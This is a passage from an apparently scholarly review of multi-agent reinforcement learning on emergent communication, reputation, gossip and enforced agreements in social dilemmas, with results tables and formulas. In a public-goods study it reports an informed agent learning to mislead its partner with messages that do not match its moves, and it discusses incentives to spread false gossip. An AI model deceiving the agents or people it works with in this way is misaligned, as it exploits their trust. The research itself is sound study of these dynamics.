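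So a learning sender can still communicate despite a conflict of interest if the listener can adapt quickly enough. However, the receiver in this game can use the sender's information to make a better choice, whereas a selfish listener in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting whatever it hears.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared agents with and without a conflict of interest in the same game. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each has its own hidden values for the items. They take turns either proposing what they would keep or ending the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they don't agree within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, neither gets anything.

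In one version, agents saw each other's proposals. In another, the proposals were hidden and the agents could only send strings of up to six arbitrary symbols. An agent then had to accept a division without seeing it, so a selfish proposer did best to claim everything, whatever it had said. Selfish agents learned from their own share, and prosocial agents from the sum of both shares. The table gives the average joint reward as a fraction of the maximum, over 20 seeds:

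| | No channel | Free symbols | Visible proposals and free symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The selfish agents gained nothing from free symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol and claimed all the items. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages, with a chance accuracy of 20 per cent. It was right 21 and 25 per cent of the time for the two selfish agents, and 26 and 81 per cent of the time for the two prosocial agents, so one prosocial agent had learned to report its values and the other to listen.

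Selfish agents negotiated when they could see each other's proposals, and adding symbols made little difference. They opened with greedy demands and then asked for less. A proposal has a fixed meaning from the start, so the agents don't have to develop a code, and it also binds the agent that makes it. The experiment doesn't show which of these two properties mattered.

The prosocial result is weak evidence about social dilemmas, because these agents shared a reward. They also had little to gain from talking, since they already reached 0.95 without it. A prosocial pair can do quite well if one agent takes everything it values.

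Prosocial agents do not always use the symbols either. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. A prosocial agent scored higher with the channel than without it in only one setting, where it could not tell its partners apart. Even then, the code differed from partner to partner. The researchers suspect that agents with name tags used them to recognise prosocial partners and ignored the messages.

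One result in the appendix fits less well with the claim that selfish agents cannot use free symbols. When the game always allowed exactly ten turns, selfish agents scored 0.74 with symbols and 0.23 with no channel. The reason is unclear, but the agents had no memory between turns, so the symbols may have helped them keep track of how many turns had passed, which matters when the last offer is take-it-or-leave-it. In that case the agents would have been using the channel, but not to bargain.

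Cao and colleagues suspect that the selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a liar. They therefore think cheap talk is more likely to work in repeated games.

Agents that start with a shared language don't have to develop a code. In the negotiation game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), free conversation between agents built on language models raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent under competitive conditions. But these models have also learned from human writing how people bargain and keep agreements, so a shared language may not be the only reason for the gain.

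### Rewarding agents for being heeded

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get selfish agents talking in Harvest and Cleanup. Five agents play, and at each time step every agent chooses a symbol as well as an action. The others see the symbol one step later. Each network has separate outputs for actions and messages. The action output learns only from the agent's own reward in the game, while the message output can also earn an influence reward:

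cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

Here mₖ is the symbol that agent k sent, sⱼ is what agent j observes, and aⱼ is j's next action. The first term in the brackets is j's action probabilities after k sends mₖ, and the second is the average of those probabilities over all the symbols k might have sent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move further apart.

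Suppose a listener goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.1 after symbol 2, and the speaker sends each symbol half the time. The average probability is 0.5, and the speaker's reward for either symbol is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the reward is zero. To calculate this reward, the training program must use the listener's policy to compute what the listener would have done after a different symbol.

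The researchers compared agents that had an influence reward with agents that had the same channel but learned to use it from their ordinary reward alone. They ran five seeds with the best settings they found for each type. In both games, the agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more reward for most of training.

The influence reward also worked without a channel, when agents earned it for affecting others through their actions. In one such version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its own influence. These were the final group rewards:

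| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through actions, using predictions | 392 | 588 |

Messages roughly doubled the group reward compared with ordinary agents, but in each game at least one version without a channel did even better. This suggests that much of the gain came from the influence reward rather than the channel. The comparison isn't exact, because agents in the versions without a channel could observe what the others had just done. In one Cleanup run without a channel, an agent moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so another agent could tell from those movements that there were apples outside its own view.

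Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had high total rewards because one fewer agent was harvesting the stock, similar to when agents in the earlier version of Harvest knocked one another out of play. The influence agents also had the best final results when the researchers weighted the group reward by how equally the agents shared it.

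An agent trained this way still harvests selfishly. It gets no reward for apples that other agents collect, and it never observes their rewards. Unlike with an ordinary selfish learner, though, its designer also rewards it for something the game does not. Its messages directly change the reward it learns from, so they are not strictly cheap talk. This gives the speaker a reason to use its symbols as soon as a listener responds at all.

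The influence reward can also reduce the motive to deceive. In Cleanup, the best results came when the message output was trained on the influence reward alone, which removed the incentive to trick another agent into cleaning the river. Jaques and colleagues add that a listener learns only from its own reward, so in the long run it should respond only to messages that help it. They expect a lying speaker to lose influence when agents meet repeatedly, but warn that this may not hold in one-shot games.

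Across 100 training runs with different settings and seeds, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). The researchers take this as evidence that the messages were useful to listeners, but it is weak evidence because runs that went well for other reasons might have produced more responsive agents.

Rewards passed between agents also seem to work better than free symbols in more recent research. Kölle (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, compared a standard method of learning free symbols with several protocols in which agents exchange tokens as rewards. Four of the token protocols produced high cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Kölle does not list the free-symbol method among the successes. The agents used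 a quantum version of Q-learning, so the results may not carry over to ordinary neural networks.

### Telling communication from noise

Jaques and colleagues used two measures to check whether the messages meant anything. Speaker consistency measures how closely an agent's symbols go with its own actions. In Lowe and colleagues' version, it is the mutual information between the message m and the action a:

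SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) × ln[ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

An agent that cleans half the time and harvests the other half scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always sends symbol 1 when cleaning and symbol 2 when harvesting. It scores 0 if its symbols are unrelated to its actions. Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but with one agent's message and another agent's next action.

Agents with the influence reward were more consistent speakers than agents without it. Their messages were also correlated with the listeners' actions, but only when influence was above average, which was less than 10 per cent of the time. That correlation is partly a result of selection, because the researchers picked out the moments when listeners were responding most.

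Lowe and colleagues showed that speaker consistency can be high even when the messages tell the listener nothing. They had two agents play games whose payoffs changed at random every round, which should have made it more useful to know the other agent's plans. With two actions per agent, speaker consistency rose to 0.20, and one agent appeared to be announcing its next move. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced each message with a random symbol before it reached the listener. Consistency was still 0.20, and the reward was practically unchanged (1.42, compared with 1.43).

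The agents' messages matched their actions because the same network produced both. The network could choose good actions only if its shared layers distinguished situations that called for different actions. The message output used the same layers, so its symbols also differed between those situations, even when the researchers left that output untrained. When the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions, consistency between the two fell to 0.03.

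Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the speaker sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the listener does. Speaker consistency measures only signalling. Instantaneous coordination is meant to measure listening but can miss it. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully, and the listener's best reply to the same announcement is sometimes left and sometimes right, depending on the payoffs. Averaged over many rounds, the replies seem unrelated to the announcements, even though the listener uses every one.

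A better test is to hold the situation fixed, change only the message and see whether the listener's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues did this in 1,000 games with random payoffs and two actions per agent. The probabilities stayed almost the same in 89 per cent of the games.

Silencing the channel after training is a poor test of whether agents use it. A network can fail when it receives an input it has never seen, such as a blank message, even if the messages it used to get were meaningless. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. But Lazaridou and Baroni note that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they don't communicate. An experimenter could rule out both explanations by training a third group with scrambled messages throughout. If agents with a working channel did better than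 this group, the content of the messages would have to be the reason.

### Training agents to signal and to listen

Eccles and colleagues turned positive signalling and positive listening into training goals. Their signalling bias encourages the sender to use a variety of symbols overall but to choose them fairly predictably in any given situation. Their listening bias encourages the listener to act differently from how it would act without messages. Neither bias specifies what a symbol should mean, and most ways of satisfying either one are useless for the task. The biases are meant to get one agent to treat the symbols as meaningful, so that the other has something to learn from.

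The researchers tried both biases in the digit game and in Treasure Hunt, where one agent can find treasure but not reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agents earned more than they could, or ever did, without communicating:

| Bias | Digit game | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
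| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order of events in the digit game supports the account of the deadlock. With the listening bias, the speaker had something to gain from communicating well before the listener did. With the signalling bias, the order was reversed.

Eccles and colleagues also tried the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, but it brought no significant improvement in either task. They point out that a speaker in the digit game can maximise its influence without conveying any information about its digit, by always sending whichever symbol changes the listener's behaviour most. Listeners should eventually learn to ignore such a symbol, but the speaker may not learn a useful code in the meantime.

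Both tasks were fully cooperative. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that in a social dilemma, an agent biased towards listening would be easier to exploit. They think this may be a smaller problem than it seems, because the biases are needed mainly to get communication started. But starting communication does not remove the incentive to mislead, so the biases address only the first of the two obstacles.

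### When random exploration helps

Random exploration can interfere with communication even when agents want the same thing. In Calvano and colleagues' model, any message might be an experiment, so the receiver responds cautiously. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and the resulting code is less than fully informative.

In a different kind of model, exploration helps cheap talk sustain cooperation. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 players on a network, each with about four neighbours. They play a form of prisoner's dilemma in which each player may send a free signal, then decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to raise its neighbour's by more. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals and what to do if it doesn't, which makes eight strategies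 in all. Players usually copy neighbours who are doing better and occasionally switch to a random strategy, rather than learning by reinforcement.

On three types of network, cooperation peaked when players switched at random about once in every thousand updates. The population went through a cycle:

1. Silent defectors dominate until a few players appear who signal and cooperate only with others who signal. These players benefit from one another and give the defectors nothing.
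2. As defectors become rare, it no longer pays to check for signals, because the model charges a small cost for strategies that require more thought. Players who signal and always cooperate take over.
3. Silent players who defect against signallers, but cooperate with other silent players, exploit them and spread.
4. Silent defectors exploit these players in turn, and the cycle begins again.

With less exploration, the population spent long periods stuck in defection. With more, random switching broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow.

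The effect of exploration on cooperation depends on which players can meet. When everyone could meet everyone else, cheap talk sustained no cooperation without exploration, and exploration added little. On networks with a few highly connected players, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. Exploration also did not restore cooperation when the temptation to defect was strong or conditional strategies were costly.

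The model leaves out the hardest part of the problem for learning agents, which is matching a signal with a response. A player in the model who switches strategy acquires both at once, but a speaker and a listener trained by reinforcement have to learn them separately. The model's players can also limit their cooperation to those who signal. Agents in Harvest and Cleanup can't easily do that, because their restraint or cleaning also benefits agents that never sent a signal.

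## Shared signals, reports and gossip in commons and public-goods games

Agents that never learn to communicate can still benefit from observing a shared signal. A shared clock is enough for them to take turns, even though it carries no information about the resource or the other agents. Messages can carry such information, including whether an agent faces a dilemma at all and which of its neighbours overharvest. But unlike a shared clock, messages allow agents to lie about either, and they may gain by doing so.

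### Fishing by a shared clock

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, had up to 64 learning agents fish a common stock. The stock s changes from one time step to the next according to

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ − Hₜ), where F(x) = x · e^(r(1 − x/S)).

Hₜ is the total catch, S is the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes, and r is the growth rate, set to 1 in most of the experiments. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If Eₜ is the sum of their efforts, together they catch

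Hₜ = Eₜ · sₜ/(2S),

or the whole stock if that is smaller. Each agent's share of the catch is proportional to its effort. The same effort brings in half as many fish when the stock is half as large, so overfishing makes everyone's later work less productive. In one setting with four agents, S was about 1.6. Two agents at full effort then catch 63 per cent of the stock in a single step, three catch 95 per cent and four catch everything.

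Each agent saw its own previous effort and catch, but not the size of the stock, the number of other agents or what they were doing. Danassis and colleagues showed all the agents the same additional number, which usually counted from 1 up to the number of agents and then started again. The count began at a random point in each episode. The comparison agents had the same rewards and learning algorithm but saw a constant instead.

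In one run with four agents, the first and third learned to fish when the signal was odd, and the second and fourth when it was even. In the same setting without the signal, all four fished at every step, at about 40 per cent effort. In another run, two agents saw a signal with three values. Each fished on a different value, and neither fished on the third.

The catch depends only on total effort, so taking turns does not by itself increase it. Two agents at full effort catch as much as four at half effort. Fallow periods also have no built-in advantage over steady fishing. Over a long episode, the average catch per step cannot exceed the most that the stock can regrow in a step, about 0.33 × S, and steady fishing can reach this maximum by always leaving about 43 per cent of S in the water. With four agents and an S of 1.6, that takes an effort of about 34 per cent each. The signal must therefore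 help mainly by making a good total effort easier to learn. Danassis and colleagues suggest that when everyone fishes at every step, each agent has to adapt to all the others' changes at once.

They measured welfare as the total catch and ran each setting eight times. These are some of the results, with S given as a fraction of the level at which the stock survives even if everyone fishes at full effort:

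| Agents | S | Catch without signal | Catch with signal | Steps before the stock ran out (maximum 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 179 | 187 | 463 → 500 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5 | 160 | 11 → 491 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 176 | 158 | 500 → 496 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 34 | 197 | 71 → 500 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 41 | 53 | 10 → 31 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 297 | 5,351 | 500 → 500 |

On average, the signal raised the catch by 258 per cent and widened the range of S at which the fish lasted for the whole episode by 46 per cent. The median gain in catch, about 19 per cent, is a better guide to what a typical group gained, because four of the 44 combinations of group size and S account for three quarters of the total behind the average. The signal made no difference where the fish were too scarce for any group to sustain, and in a few settings the catch was slightly lower with it.

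The signal helped most where groups without it did almost as badly as possible. With the signal, eight agents that would otherwise have wiped out the stock in 11 steps kept fishing for nearly the whole episode. In the last row, the stock survived either way, but without the signal it stayed so low that there was little to catch. The best steady effort would have brought in about 8,400, so the signal raised the group's total from 4 per cent of that amount to 64 per cent.

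It is less certain that the agents needed to share the signal. Their networks had no memory, so the shared count also let each agent track time. Danassis and colleagues compared it only with a constant. They did not test a group in which each agent's count started at its own random point, which would have let the agents track time without a common schedule. With 32 agents, the average gain rose from 263 per cent with a count of 16 values to 474 per cent with 48.

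### Coordination without a speaker

Game theorists have a name for what a shared signal can achieve. Suppose two people fish the same bay, and each can fish hard or lightly. The payoffs are those that Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, used in an experiment with people:

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **A fishes hard** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

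Each wants to fish hard if the other fishes lightly, and lightly if the other fishes hard. The game, known as chicken, has one equilibrium in which A fishes hard and another in which B does. If neither knows whose turn it is to fish hard, their best equilibrium is to choose at random, each fishing hard with probability 0.4. They then average 5.4 each, and on 16 per cent of days both fish hard and get nothing.

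They could instead use the calendar, with A fishing hard on odd dates and B on even ones, so that each averages 6. Neither gains by breaking the pattern. On an odd date, B gets 3 by fishing lightly and would get 0 by fishing hard, while A gets 9 by fishing hard and would get 7 by fishing lightly. This is a correlated equilibrium, a rule that ties each player's action to a signal and that each player does best to follow if the others do. Neither fisher has told the other anything, and the date is unrelated to the fish. They only need to have settled on the same rule, which the agents in the fishery did through training.

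Private signals can do a little better. Suppose a go-between picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: A fishes hard, B fishes hard, or both fish lightly. The go-between then tells each fisher only their own part. A fisher told to fish lightly doesn't know whether the other is fishing hard, so obeying brings (3 + 7)/2 = 5 on average and disobeying brings (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. Both obey, and each averages 6.33. A number that everyone can see, like the one in the fishery, cannot produce this result in a single round, because each fisher would know when the other was fishing lightly and would then fish hard.

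No signal can resolve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, because defecting remains the better choice after any signal. A signal helps agents decide who fishes when, provided that each of them would rather wait than fish out of turn. In the four-agent setting above, if an agent joined two others in fishing at full effort, only 5 per cent of the stock would be left, which would hurt that agent too, so the game resembles chicken. With 64 agents, one more agent fishing does much less damage, and the temptation to fish out of turn is probably greater. Danassis and colleagues did not check whether an agent that ignored the schedule would earn more than the others, so it isn't clear how much of a dilemma their signal overcame.

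People seem to notice when a recommendation gives them a reason to disobey. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, they typically followed recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium and gave higher payoffs than the game's ordinary equilibria. One set of recommendations told both players to hold back in 80 per cent of cases. Players would have averaged 6.8 if both obeyed, but a player told to hold back could expect 8 by disobeying and about 6.6 by obeying. People followed these recommendations less often than the ones that gave them no reason to disobey.

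A shared signal fails if agents lose it or read it differently. If the second and fourth agents in the four-agent run fell one step behind, all four would fish at the same time and, at full effort, take all the fish in one step. A group that fishes steadily without a signal avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on a schedule.

### Reports about how far interests agree

An agent may also be unsure whether it is in a dilemma. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, trained agents on public-good games that differ only in the multiplier f. Each of n agents has four coins and contributes all or none of them. Each contributed coin brings the group f coins, of which the contributor gets f/n.

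If f is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total. If f is above n, contributing is best for each agent whatever the others do. The game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and n. With two agents and f = 1.5, each finishes with 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, it finishes with 3 and its partner with 7.

In each round, the program drew f from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Some agents saw it exactly, while others saw it with random noise. Agents with a channel then sent one of several symbols without a fixed meaning, and all of them chose at once. The researchers also gave some of the unsure agents a statistical model that estimated which game a noisy reading came from. The table shows how often agents contributed, first without the channel and then with it, averaged over 80 runs:

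| | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 2.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents know f | 0 → 8% | 2 → 32% | 100 → 93% | 100 → 95% |
| Both slightly unsure, with the model | 0 → 18% | 16 → 65% | 76 → 92% | 98 → 99% |
| One agent knows f | 0 → 9% | 1 → 17% | 100 → 89% | 100 → 90% |
| Its very unsure partner, without the model | 17 → 95% | 36 → 96% | 61 → 97% | 80 → 97% |

When both agents were equally unsure, talk raised contributions in the dilemma from 16 to 65 per cent. Combining their readings doesn't explain the rise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so an agent in the dilemma sees a value above 2, and mistakes the game for one where contributing raises its own payoff, about 16 per cent of the time. Averaging two readings would cut such mistakes to about 8 per cent. Selfish agents that shared honest reports should therefore have contributed less in the dilemma. At f = 2.5, contributions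 did reach the 92 per cent that the same calculation predicts.

Something other than better information must have raised contributions when f was 1.5. Agents that knew f exactly also contributed more with a channel, though less than the unsure ones, a difference Orzan and colleagues leave for later work. The training may be one cause. They used the signalling and listening biases of Eccles and colleagues, which reward agents for sending varied symbols and for reacting to them. An agent rewarded for reacting may contribute more often than its payoff from the game would justify. Orzan and colleagues did not run agents with a channel but without the biases.

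### How an informed agent misled its partner

In the last two rows of the table, only one agent knew f and only that agent could send messages. Its partner ended up contributing at least 95 per cent of the time in all four games, including the one where contributing is a waste. The informed agent mostly kept its coins when f was low. Orzan and colleagues call this deception, since the informed agent's moves did not match its messages. The partner probably learned nothing useful about f from the messages, because a listener that could tell the games apart would not contribute equally often in all of them.

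The contribution rates imply that the informed agent's average payoff rose from about 7.5 coins to 8.7, while its partner's fell from 7.5 to 6.9. The partner would have earned more by going back to its own noisy readings. In theory, a listener that learns from its own reward should stop responding to messages that lower that reward, but here the listening bias rewarded it for continuing to respond. Eccles and colleagues had acknowledged this risk.

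The statistical model gave some protection. Partners that had it contributed 47 per cent of the time at f = 0.5 with the channel, compared with 36 per cent without. Orzan and colleagues think agents with a better idea of the game depend less on what others tell them.

Unequal information may not fully explain why communication helped the equally unsure agents but harmed the partner of an informed agent, because that partner also had a noisier reading of f. Its noise had a standard deviation of 2, four times that of the equally unsure agents, so its reading fell within 0.5 of the true value only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for theirs. If it had seen f as clearly as they did, it might have relied on messages less and lost less.

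With three agents and multipliers up to 5.5, the channel often hurt even when everyone had the same information. Agents that knew f contributed 95 per cent of the time at f = 3.5 without a channel but 33 per cent with one, although contributing was each agent's best choice. Three equally unsure agents with the statistical model contributed more in the dilemmas when they could talk. But talking also raised their contribution rate at f = 0.5 from 1 to 73 per cent and lowered it at the highest f. Their average payoff over all six games rose only from 10.4 to 10.5 coins, while two equally unsure agents gained about 5 per cent.

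### Reputation in place of messages

In a follow-up, *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) removed the channel and tried other ways to help unsure agents. They drew pairs of agents from a pool of ten, and each pair played 200 rounds of one game. Each agent could see whether its partner's reputation was good or bad. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation was good, or by refusing to contribute when it was bad. The program updated the reputations itself, almost without error, so no agent could lie about another. It left reputations unchanged in games where contributing was a waste.

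They also tried an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates itself instead of receiving from the game. The agent calculated the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself, and this payoff made up 90 per cent of its reward. An agent playing against its copy earns more by contributing whenever f is above 1, because the copy contributes too.

The noise had a standard deviation of 2, and agents contributed at these rates:

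| | f = 0.5 (a waste) | f = 1.5 (dilemma) | f = 3.5 (best for all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know f | 0% | 78% | 98% |
| Agents unsure | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| Unsure, with reputation | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| Unsure, with intrinsic reward | 31% | 45% | 78% |
| Unsure, with both | 30% | 49% | 83% |

Both mechanisms raised contributions in the dilemma, but they also raised them at f = 0.5, so some of the improvement is a general readiness to contribute. The 78 per cent in the first row is surprising for selfish agents that know they are in a dilemma. Orzan and colleagues suspect that the networks carried over behaviour learned in games with a high f, which made up more of the training range than games with a low f.

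When programmed agents that always followed the reputation rule made up half the pool, contributions at 1.5 rose to 64 per cent with reputation alone, though this average apparently includes the programmed agents' own moves. Programming half the agents to behave well also makes the dilemma less severe from the start.

### Gossip about who overharvests

Public records of this kind need somebody to keep them. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, let reputations spread from agent to agent instead, in Harvest and in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent holds an opinion of every other, from −1 to 1. When it sees another agent do something good or bad, it updates its opinion to

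ω = α · o + (1 − α) · σ,

where o is its earlier opinion, σ is +1 for good behaviour and −1 for bad, and α sets how slowly opinions change. It then replaces this opinion with the average of its own and those of all the agents within a certain distance, leaving out the one they are judging. If the distance is zero, everyone keeps their opinions private. If it is unlimited, everyone ends up with the same opinions.

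The agents judge one another by standards they were given. In Harvest, an observer marks an agent down for eating one of the last two apples in view, and marks it up for standing next to such an apple and leaving it. If the observer sees no apples, it marks down everyone in sight. It also marks down an agent for firing the beam at somebody in good standing, but not for firing at an agent with a bad reputation. Each agent sees which of its neighbours it thinks badly of.

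Most importantly, an agent's reputation is part of its reward. The training program averages the whole group's opinions of the agent over recent observations and adds the result to its game payoff. This changes the dilemma itself by making cooperation the selfish choice. In Wu's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Among cooperators, a steady defector would get 3 − 1 = 2 per round once its reputation had fallen to its lowest value, while a steady cooperator would get 2 + 1 = 3.

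In groups of five that changed every round, agents without reputation learned to always defect, while those with reputation learned to cooperate about 95 per cent of the time. How widely they gossiped made little difference. Wu reports no results for agents that kept their opinions private in this game, so the results do not show whether gossip itself increased cooperation.

The Harvest experiment does include such agents. Ten agents played in each of ten runs per condition:

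| | Apples per agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | Peaked near 67, then fell to about 50 | Apples collected ever earlier in the episode; least peaceful |
| Reputation, private opinions | Above 110 | Timing of harvests varied a great deal between runs |
| Reputation, gossip with nearby agents | Above 110 | More sustainable, about as equal and peaceful as with private opinions |
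| Reputation, gossip with everyone | Highest | Most sustainable, but least equal |

Agents rewarded for a good reputation harvested more than twice as many apples as those that weren't, even when they never gossiped, so most of the gain came from the reward. Gossip increased the harvest somewhat, but had a clearer effect on its timing. Agents that gossiped left more apples for later in the episode, and did so more consistently from run to run.

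Gossip may have worked partly by making the penalty heavier. Suppose only one of the nine other agents ever sees an agent strip a patch. If opinions are private, the witness's opinion can fall no lower than −1 and the others' stay at 0, so the culprit's reputation cannot fall below −1/9. If everyone shares opinions, the others' opinions move towards the witness's after each new offence, and the culprit's reputation can eventually fall to −1. The agents that gossiped thus differed from those that didn't both in what they knew and in how heavily they could be penalised for stripping a patch.

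The same process can give an agent a reputation it doesn't deserve. An agent that enters a patch after others have stripped it gets a bad mark from everyone who sees it there, and with unlimited gossip those marks reach the whole group. Others can then fire at it without penalty. Wu suggests that repeated attacks on such agents may be why the harvest was least equal when everyone shared opinions, and that agents with bad reputations may have had trouble repairing them. Gossip limited to nearby agents kept most of the gains in sustainability without this loss of equality.

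Agents also could not lie, because the program passed on every opinion truthfully. The averaging rule would offer little protection against a liar. If an agent starts with a perfect reputation of 1, and one of the nine others always reports −1 while the other eight average honestly, the agent loses its good reputation after six steps of a 1,000-step episode, provided nobody observes it in the meantime. A selfish agent in Harvest would have good reason to lie this way, because it could then remove a competitor from the game without losing any reputation itself. Wu suggests dishonest gossip as a subject for further work.

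## Offers, negotiations and binding agreements

Several research groups have let learning agents make binding agreements, whose terms the environment enforces once the parties accept them. The agents usually cooperate more as a result, but in one well-known simulation they did so before they could have learned anything about bargaining.

### Proposals in a climate economy

RICE-N simulates the world's climate and economy, with 27 regions as learning agents. Its developers, including Stephan Zheng of the AI-Economist, released it in 2022. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. In each five-year time step, a region decides how much to save, how much to trade, what tariffs to charge and how much to cut its emissions. These cuts, called mitigation, are a public good because the region pays for them but every region benefits from the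 cooler climate. A region's reward depends on how much its people consume.

Rawat describes the simpler of two negotiation protocols, which precedes these decisions in every time step:

1. Each region sends every other region a proposal with two numbers, the mitigation rate it promises and the rate it wants in return.
2. Each region accepts or refuses the proposals it has received.
3. For each region, the simulation finds the highest rate to which any accepted proposal commits it. That rate becomes the region's minimum.
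4. The regions choose their actions, but the simulation disables any mitigation rate below the minimum.

Suppose rates run from 0 to 9. Region A promises 4 and asks B for 6, and B accepts. B also accepts a proposal from C that asks for only 3. B must now choose a rate of at least 6, and A a rate of at least 4. The program enforces B's commitment by removing rates 0 to 5 from its list of actions, a technique called action masking, so compliance doesn't depend on B's honesty or fear of retaliation.

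Zhang and colleagues report that both protocols significantly reduce warming compared with no negotiation, with a minor drop in production, and spread the cost of mitigation more evenly across regions. The mask can produce much the same result without any skill from the agents, so these results do not by themselves show that the agents resolved the dilemma by negotiating. In *AI4GCC*, a critique written for a competition based on RICE-N, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) found that the bilateral protocol did better after a single episode of training than after extensive training.

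After one episode of training, agents still act almost at random. Each region sends 26 proposals and receives 26, so it has 52 chances to be committed to a high rate. If rates are random and regions accept half of all proposals, the chance that a region must mitigate at the maximum rate is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent. Agents that train for longer presumably learn to refuse expensive proposals, which would explain why the results get worse with more training. Renting and colleagues took advantage of this by entering three protocols with practically untrained agents in the part of the competition that rewarded only the final scores.

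### Free-riding by refusing to sign

Even under perfect enforcement, regions can refuse a proposal, so the temptation to free-ride moves from choosing a mitigation rate to choosing whether to accept a proposed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of mitigation costs a region 3 and benefits each of the 27 regions by 1, including the region that pays. If all mitigate, each gains 27 − 3 = 24. But a region that refuses every proposal while the other 26 commit to mitigating gains 26. If only two regions make a deal, each loses 1, since each pays 3 and gets 2.

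The economist William Nordhaus proposed dealing with this problem through climate clubs, in which countries with a common emissions target charge a tariff on goods from countries outside the group. In the example, any tariff that cost the refusing region more than 2 would make joining worthwhile.

In their competition entry *AI4GCC*, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) built a negotiation protocol for RICE-N called Basic Club. Every five years, regions propose mitigation levels and accept or reject one another's proposals. Each region commits to the highest level it has accepted, and regions with the same level form a club. The limits on a club's tariffs are higher for exporters that mitigate less. For example, a club at level 9 must set a tariff of at least 3 on a region at level 7, while a club at level 6 can set a tariff of at most 2 on a region at level 8.

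Temperatures rose by 4.43°C over a century with no protocol and by 2.09°C with the club. They rose by 3.20°C in a variant where members could commit to a level and then ignore it, so about half of the improvement disappeared once regions were free to break their commitments. The remaining half may not be evidence of restraint, since the rise might also have been roughly midway between the two extremes if members had tossed a coin over whether to defect.

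The tariffs can't have held the clubs together, because in this version of RICE-N they did not harm the regions that faced them. Renting and colleagues trained agents without negotiation for 100,000 episodes, then picked a region at random and had all the others charge it a high tariff. That region's reward was no different from that of a region that faced no tariffs. The simulation subtracted all exports from the exporter's consumption regardless of the tariff, while the tariff reduced the importer's consumption. In a separate test, imposing tariffs lowered a region's own reward by up to 6.5 per cent. Refusing to trade didn't work as a threat either, because every region's reward rose when trade stopped.

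It isn't clear that the agents faced a social dilemma, because the regions might not have earned higher rewards if they had all mitigated. Renting and colleagues ran the simulation 100,000 times with all regions taking the same fixed actions, and the highest reward came with a poor climate score. Without any mitigation, warming reduced the regions' output by only about 8.5 per cent. When the researchers extended the simulation to 300 years, the damage rose to about 22 per cent, but the trained agents mitigated no more than before.

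Wozny later co-authored the 2025 paper with the developers of RICE-N. According to Rawat, foreign tariffs do reduce a region's consumption in that paper's version of the model, which would give clubs the leverage they had lacked. Rawat also reports that clubs backed by tariffs sustained themselves in the settings tested, and relays the developers' warning that a uniform tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology with them.

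### The same proposals with and without a penalty

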